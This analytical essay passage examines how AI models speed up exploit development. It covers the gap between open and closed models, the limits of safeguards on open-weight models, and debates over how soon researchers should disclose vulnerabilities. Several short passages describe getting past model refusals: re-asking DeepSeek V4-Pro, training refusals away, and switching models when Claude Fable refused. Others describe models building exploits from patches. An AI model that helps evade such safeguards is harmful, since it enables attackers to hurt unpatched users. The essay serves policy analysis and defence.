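AISI measured the gap by matching each open model to the earlier closed model that performed most like it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on separate tasks, a gap of four months. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

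The gap of four to seven months between closed and open models is not a large difference in ability. AISI estimates that the length of task models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, so closed models can finish tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. Price may matter more to many attackers. An attempt at The Last Ones that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

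The gap could also widen. AISI's comparison doesn't show whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had not done so by July, judging by its ExploitBench results. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6 Pro later scored 17.8 percent on ExploitGym, close to Mythos Preview's 17.5 percent in the original test. If the two tests were run in comparable ways, an open model matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws within eight months. If the gap measured in July holds for GPT-6 Astra, open models will match it between January and April 2027.

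Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can easily train away its refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got past the refusal just by asking again. Filtering the training data is the only one of the three restrictions with good evidence of surviving much retraining, but the developer of an open model has to be willing to do it, and it may work least well for security.

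### What criminals use

The NCSC's November 2026 report describes cheap open models and resold access, which suggests that attackers already get around the restrictions on closed models. But a resold account would normally be an ordinary one with the usual safeguards, so the buyer gets anonymity more than extra capability.

Martin reports that the attackers' most prominent software framework at the time was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission. Since the NCSC found no new weaknesses exploited in these attacks, withholding the strongest models would probably have prevented few of them. Such attackers need a cheap model that never refuses requests, and the strongest models are expensive and sometimes refuse.

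It's harder to tell how much AI has increased the total number of attacks. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The rise that the NCSC reported in November was in attacks that involved AI, and some of those attackers would presumably have attacked without it, but more slowly.

### What the delay is worth

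Even if restrictions can't keep a capability from attackers permanently, they can give defenders time to use it first. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the patches.

Suppose MeterDesk's developers use a closed model to find a flaw 30 days after the model's release. They need 14 days to fix it, and a water utility needs another 40 to install the patch. The utility is patched 84 days after the release, before an open model with the same ability appears at four months. Now suppose the flaw is in pump-control software that the utility can update only during a yearly shutdown. In the worst case, the utility waits a full year to install the finished patch, and the whole process takes 409 days. Even if the open model took seven months to appear, or about 210 days, the utility would be exposed for about another 200.

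Large software makers have used the time to fix many vulnerabilities. The head of the NCSC said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Many of the Linux fixes may be minor, though.

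Volunteer projects have been slower. By 2 November, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the findings the company had reported to them. Many of those reports came after April, so the eventual share will be higher. Still, seven months is the top of AISI's range, and most of the findings were unpatched near the end of that period.

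The delay is also wasted if the restrictions keep defenders from using the model. If only fifty organisations can use a closed model, everyone else benefits when those organisations fix shared software, but gets no head start of their own. Wider access lets more defenders search for vulnerabilities but makes misuse and resale of access more likely. Vetted access for many small maintainers would be a sensible compromise, provided someone also pays for the time they spend writing fixes.

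Some defenders can make use of the months even without access to AI. After the Zero Energy results in December, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A utility that can't update its pump controls until next summer can probably still disconnect them from the internet this week.

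## What security researchers can withhold: writeups, exploit code and vulnerability details

AI developers can restrict their own models, but they don't control what security researchers publish. Researchers could withhold writeups, exploit code or vulnerability details. People were already arguing about this kind of secrecy in the nineteenth century.

### From locks to software

In 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs embarrassed two leading English lockmakers by picking their locks. Two years later, Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* defended open discussion of such weaknesses. In a signed passage, its editor, Charles Tomlinson, argues that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than a book could teach them, while honest owners can't guard against a weakness they have never heard of. He compares this to a London scandal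 over adulterated milk, which taught milkmen nothing new but made buyers more careful.

The argument for disclosing a lock's weaknesses works only if burglars already know them and owners can respond. An owner who can't afford a new lock gains little from learning that the old one is weak.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands (Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the original French). People often cite this rule in favour of publishing, but Petitcolas points out that it only requires designers to assume their method is public, which doesn't necessarily mean it should be. A version of MeterDesk that checks who owns each account would meet this standard, because knowing how the web addresses work wouldn't help a stranger. The version without this check fails it, and until there is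 a patch, customers are safe only as long as nobody notices the flaw. Kerckhoffs's rule is a good reason to fix the flaw, but it doesn't settle when whoever found it should publish.

Around 2000, software makers and researchers argued over whether researchers should publish the details of security flaws. In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the usual practice of publishing flaws "information anarchy" (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*). He wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves.

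Schneier defended full disclosure, the immediate publication of all details of a flaw, in a 2007 essay. He argued that a flaw hurts a product's users much more than its maker, so the maker has little reason to spend money on a fix until bad publicity forces it to. He wrote that makers ignored private reports, dismissed flaws announced without details as "theoretical", and began fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published everything.

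The two sides eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline she sets, often 90 days. Schneier accepted this compromise only while full disclosure remained a real threat. Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) had already made a similar argument against him, that the threat of disclosure is what forces makers to act. A researcher who promised never to publish the MeterDesk flaw would therefore lose most of her influence over its maker.

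### Faster fixes and more attacks

There is evidence both for and against disclosing vulnerabilities. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made software makers about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to show that the number of attacks on a flaw rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure.

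Both findings can be true, but the second is weaker evidence against disclosure than it looks, because it counts attacks without measuring the harm they did. Someone with a secret exploit tends to save it for a few valuable targets, whereas attackers use public exploits indiscriminately. Bilge and Dumitraş also found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of about ten months, so secrecy hadn't protected those victims. Disclosure often comes with a patch, so the rise in attacks doesn't show how much attackers learned from the published details and how much from the patch.

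A harder objection is that researchers may be looking for flaws that attackers would never have found. Shostack + Friends mentions work by Eric Rescorla, who concluded that finding vulnerabilities isn't a good idea. If a product has thousands of flaws and attackers rarely find the same ones as researchers, each publication mostly gives attackers something new. This objection weakens as people more often find the same flaws independently.

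### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes when attackers and defenders benefit from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" where they can use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain when they didn't already know about the problem, an effective fix is possible, and the fix is easy to distribute.

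Software flaws usually meet these conditions well. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher discovered how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so landlords were warned but had no cheap way to fix the problem. Some software is also hard to fix quickly, such as pump-control software that a utility can update only once a year.

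An AI agent can turn a published description of a vulnerability into an exploit for someone who couldn't have written one herself, so more attackers benefit from each publication. But agents also find flaws without help, which partly offsets this effect because well-equipped attackers need publications less.

### The argument for publishing less

Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's adversary simulation work, worries mainly about less skilled attackers. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he argues that six years ago, someone who read a post about a new technique still had to set up a lab, fix what went wrong and practise, which gave defenders time to respond. Now the same post can become training data for a model that does much of this work. Fussell isn't against sharing, and thinks its value to professionals has usually outweighed the harm, but he doubts that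 this will continue.

The full argument for withholding writeups needs four premises:

- models get better at attacking by learning from writeups;
- attackers and their models would have no good substitute for new writeups;
- enough researchers would hold back together; and
- defenders would lose less than attackers.

The evidence that models learn from writeups is mixed. Giving 2025 models a writeup of the challenge they were attempting raised their success rate by about 33 percentage points, while writeups of other challenges hardly helped. An agent attacking a particular product would therefore benefit most from reading about that product's flaw during the attack, and a researcher can delay this benefit by publishing later.

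Delaying publication does much less to keep a technique out of training data. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list thread among open-source maintainers, Dahlman (2026) notes that the lists where maintainers share unpublished flaws allow at most 14 days of secrecy, far less than the time it takes to train a large model. Even a 90-day delay would only move a writeup from one model's training data to the next one's. To keep a technique out of training, researchers would have to withhold it permanently.

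### Exploits made from patches

The premise about substitutes has the most evidence against it, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch. Few people used to have the skill to do this. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could do it without a writeup.

Each model received 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code, along with copies of the program from before and after each fix, but had no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. It also worked on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, without source code. It caused a crash with 18 of them and gained full control with eight, at a cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft disclosed all the Windows flaws after the models' training data ended, so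 the models can't have learned the answers from old writeups.

The exploits weren't complete attacks. The Firefox test used the browser's engine on its own, and the Windows exploits need an account on the machine. Mythos Preview also failed to exploit 10 of the Firefox flaws and 13 of the Windows ones. Writeups might have helped with some of these failures, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test that. Claude Opus 4.8 produced only two Firefox exploits and none for Windows, so patches were a much poorer substitute for writeups when the model was weaker. Attackers without access to the strongest models may still depend on writeups, though open-weight models have since come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

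A real-world test came on 17 July 2026, when WordPress, which runs an estimated 500 million websites, released a patch for two flaws that together let an anonymous visitor take over a site. The company whose researcher had found the flaws withheld the technical details to give defenders time, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026).

University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) estimates that attacks began about 90 minutes after the patch came out. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) puts the first probing at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt to exploit one of the flaws 13 minutes later. Two days later, a security firm had verified more than two dozen different exploits, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*. Searchlight Cyber published its writeup on 20 July because exploits were already circulating.

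Some of the early traffic may have come from researchers, and trying to exploit one flaw is not the same as taking over a system. The silence may have delayed successful attacks by a day or so, but it can't have delayed the first attempts by more than about 90 minutes. Tenable reports that people attribute the speed to AI tools, which is plausible, but such a serious flaw in such popular software would have attracted many skilled people anyway.

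Attackers sometimes need only a rumour of a flaw, even less than a patch, to develop an exploit. PentesterLab (2026) describes a flaw in Fastjson, a widely used programming library, that researchers had mentioned publicly without giving details. Other people began looking and had working exploits before the full writeup came out. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, shared a fix for discussion and saw probes for the flaw it addressed on his website within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy then found the exploit with his own agents, switching to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, now also warns that a rumour can be enough.

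Watching for such fixes is easy to automate. zabuqasem's *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* describes a tool that has a model read each change to ten open-source projects and judge whether it fixes a vulnerability. In three months, the tool flagged 152 changes. Of these, 47 fixed flaws that later had CVE entries, and 41 were false alarms. It spotted 35 of the flaws an average of two days before their public disclosure. An attacker can tolerate that many false alarms because checking one takes little effort.

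Extra detail can still speed up exploit development. According to Willison, a video did so for a serious PHP flaw that became public in October 2026.

### What a 90-day delay removes

Suppose a maker releases a patch on day 0, and an agent builds an exploit from it within six hours. Half of users have installed the patch by day 30, and the researcher holds her writeup until day 90. If the unpatched share keeps halving every 30 days, the share still exposed on day t is

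u(t) = 2^(−t/30)

or one user in eight on day 90. To find the average user's exposure to an attacker whose exploit is ready on day T, add up the unpatched share from that day on:

∫ u(t) dt from T to ∞ = (30 / ln 2) · 2^(−T/30) ≈ 43.3 · 2^(−T/30)

The answer is in days. How much of this the delay removes depends on how the attacker gets her exploit.

| Attacker | Exposure if the writeup appears on day 0 | Exposure if it appears on day 90 | Removed by the delay |
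|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an agent on the patch | 43.0 days | 43.0 days | none |
| Needs the writeup, and nobody else publishes | 43.3 days | 5.4 days | 37.9 days |
| Can copy a public exploit, which appears on day 2 | 43.3 days | 41.3 days | 2.0 days |

The delay removes nearly all of the danger from people who need the writeup, provided that nobody else publishes an exploit. If someone publishes one on day 2, as happened with WordPress, almost all of that benefit disappears. If people who need the writeup account for a fifth of the threat and everyone else uses agents, the delay removes at most 7.6 of the 43 days.

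How much a delay helps also depends on how quickly users patch. If half of users updated within two days, the average exposure would be only about three days, so a delay could remove little of it. If utilities could update their pump controls only at a yearly shutdown, and the shutdowns were spread evenly through the year, three quarters of the utilities would still be exposed when the writeup came out.

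The case for secrecy is much stronger before a patch exists. Every user is exposed, and attackers can't learn about the flaw by studying the patch. The main risk is that someone else finds the same flaw while the maker is working on a fix.

### Shorter deadlines

That risk is growing. If attackers have a 1 percent chance each month of finding a particular flaw, a three-month wait gives them about a 3 percent chance. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, the figure is

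1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 0.49

or 49 percent. A 90-day wait that was safe enough in the first case would be a bad bet in the second.

Two leading finders of vulnerabilities shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the change at one of them, Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Project Zero will publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, and this wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a patch.

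Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets disclosure deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says it is seeing more cases of different people finding the same flaw. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic will negotiate longer ones for software that is hard to update.

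The two policies differ on what to do after a patch. Project Zero considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a patched flaw immediately, so it thinks further delay only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before sharing full technical details. In the example above, a 30-day delay would halve the exposure to people who need the writeup but wouldn't change the exposure to agents. Anthropic's choice makes sense if many people still need the writeup and nobody publishes an exploit during the delay, but the WordPress case suggests that somebody will publish one for the most important flaws.

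The policies also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. This is a good reason not to assume that a minor flaw will stay secret. But a software maker with forty reports and three developers has to decide which flaws to fix first, and Anthropic's longer deadline for less severe flaws makes that easier.

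Vendors persuaded Project Zero to shorten its disclosure deadlines gradually. If it had moved to 30 days at once, some vendors might have fixed the flaws it reported before more dangerous ones, and others might have stopped trying to meet the deadline.

Some open-source maintainers want to go further. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, was "sorely tempted" to assume that others can easily find any flaw that a language model found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Coopersmith (2026) replied in the same thread that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seem to agree. These maintainers are partly reacting to their workload, and Stanley later described his team's processes as "bursting at the seams". According to Willison, the file-transfer project rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40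 in a single month of 2026.

Others defend coordination. Writing for Red Hat, a software company, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process run by people who trust each other. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, reports that OpenAI has proposed a five-stage plan, based on its experience with PHP, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Coordination can be slow, however. In the PHP case, by Willison's timeline, the finders reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP acknowledged them four weeks later, and the patches came out on 21 October.

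Projects can also try to hide the fix itself. tl;dr sec summarises Madhavapeddy's doubts about this and two other options. Developers can prepare a patch in a private copy of the project on GitHub, but then they lose its automated tests. They can release fixes continuously, as Chrome does, but a library may be part of a hundred products that its developers don't control. Large cloud companies can block attacks before they reach a customer's server, but most open-source users don't have that protection.

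PentesterLab's founder, Louis Nyffenegger, suggests disguising security fixes as routine improvements, because burying a fix among irrelevant changes no longer hides it from a model that can read thousands of lines. Tarreau (2026), another maintainer in the thread, already leaves unneeded details out of his descriptions of fixes. But people who package software for others also rely on those descriptions. Yves-Alexis Perez, whom Greg KH (2026) quotes, objected that his team misses security fixes when nobody points them out.

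The opposite response is to announce every fix immediately. In Nine Nines' *Security strategy in the age of AI*, a developer recounts that the organisation that assigns CVE entries for the programming language Erlang published some as soon as he uploaded his fixes for testing. It reasoned that attackers could already find the flaws by having AI read the changes.

### Can enough researchers hold back?

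Withholding works only if nearly everyone who knows something stays quiet. Suppose 24 groups independently build an exploit for the same flaw, roughly the number seen in the WordPress case, and each has only a 5 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is

0.95^24 ≈ 0.29

or 29 percent. Finders have good reasons to publish, since a famous writeup can bring a researcher a job or her company new clients.

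Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else would publish anyway. They argue that researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is a fair test of an individual's conduct, but it is less useful for predicting what a field with thousands of independent members will do.

A small group of specialists could withhold a new technique more easily than thousands of people could withhold the details of a patched flaw, and there may be no patch that reveals the technique. In IBM's article, Fussell predicts that introductory material will stay public while the most advanced work moves into invitation-only groups. He already sees conference speakers describing techniques without releasing the code.

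Even if security researchers withheld everything they could, this would affect only new work. Anyone may have copies of the Exploit-DB archive and the thousands of CTF writeups that researchers have already gathered for training. Agents can also practise on old or generated challenges without new writeups, as long as they sometimes succeed.

The problem of existing copies also came up when NHS England, which runs England's public health service, closed some of its source code. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes guidance that made code private by default and named Mythos as an example of models that can analyse large amounts of code. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary. The code's licence allowed copying, and Terence Eden, who wrote shkspr.mobi's *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*, helped to back up every NHS repository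 so that people could republish the code.

In May 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service advised departments to keep code open by default. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, reads this as a response to the NHS. The guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, concedes that source code can help attackers work faster, and that AI may increase this advantage. It argues that unfixed weaknesses matter more, that attackers can study a running service without its code, and that closing the code can reduce the pressure to fix it. Departments may still close code when they can describe how publishing it could realistically cause harm. This seems a better rule than closing everything, but it assumes that a department has people to fix weaknesses.

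CTF organisers have mostly restricted AI use during competitions, which doesn't keep writeups out of training data. Some platforms let organisers allow or limit AI, according to CyLab Security Academy. *CTFs and AI*, by cryptax, lists further options, such as separate scoreboards and asking players to report their AI use, as NorthSec did in 2026. Both depend on players being honest. Snyk, the security company that runs *Fetch the Flag CTF 2026* (2026), still publishes official writeups and promotes those by players. kabir.au expects models to keep improving at security for as long as CTFs exist, but defends the competitions as a way for people to share techniques.

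Junk reports have been a more immediate problem for bug bounty programmes than training data, and they led curl to stop paying bounties. Curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne in March 2026 after finding GitHub inadequate, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

### Who loses when knowledge becomes private

Students who can't find new writeups can't turn to the author's colleagues, whom they don't know yet. IBM's Fussell concedes that newcomers would find it harder to enter the field, and that companies which build detection rules from public research would have to pay for private partnerships. He also sees benefits, because good techniques would work for longer and the gap between professionals and casual attackers would widen again. But those techniques would work for longer for criminals and spies who have them, as well as for penetration testers.

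Defenders also need details after a patch. An administrator who installs the WordPress update three days late has to check whether someone got in first, and she can learn from a writeup what to look for in the logs. A researcher could give her this information without publishing an exploit, but the same information would also help an attacker's agent find the flaw. Skilled attackers can do without the writeup more easily than the administrator of a small site can, so the premise that withholding details hurts defenders less than attackers is probably false for most patched flaws. It is more plausible for techniques with no good defence, because defenders can do little with the details.

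The WordPress case also shows that sharing information selectively can favor paying customers. Searchlight Cyber warned its customers two days before the patch and gave them ways to protect themselves. Wordfence's paying customers received a firewall rule on the day of the patch, while its free users had to wait 30 days. The companies need income to fund this research, but millions of sites stayed vulnerable after the patch, and the owners of small sites are the least likely to pay for early warning.

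Access to the strongest models creates a similar divide. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that governments, intelligence agencies and banks sought access to Anthropic's model to search their own systems. If researchers published less as well, large organisations could replace public writeups with their own models and staff, but a volunteer project or a small water utility could not.

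### China's rules

China has restricted the publication of vulnerability details by law since September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw's details before a patch is ready, and may not share information about an undisclosed flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker. The rules also ban releasing tools made to harm networks by exploiting flaws.

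The ministry soon showed it would enforce them. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, to its volunteer developers. The next month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

The rules have probably also given the Chinese state a supply of unpatched flaws. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the vulnerability reports it receives with organisations that work with China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules were helping state-backed Chinese groups to use more zero-days. Neither source shows how many attacks the rules caused, because those groups were already becoming more skilled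 and outsiders can't see where they get the flaws they use.

The Chinese rules are an imperfect guide to the effects of voluntary restraint. They were not written with AI training in mind, and they still let researchers publish once a patch exists. Researchers who kept their work in private groups would not have to send a copy to any government, though an intelligence agency could try to join the groups or buy the work from their members.
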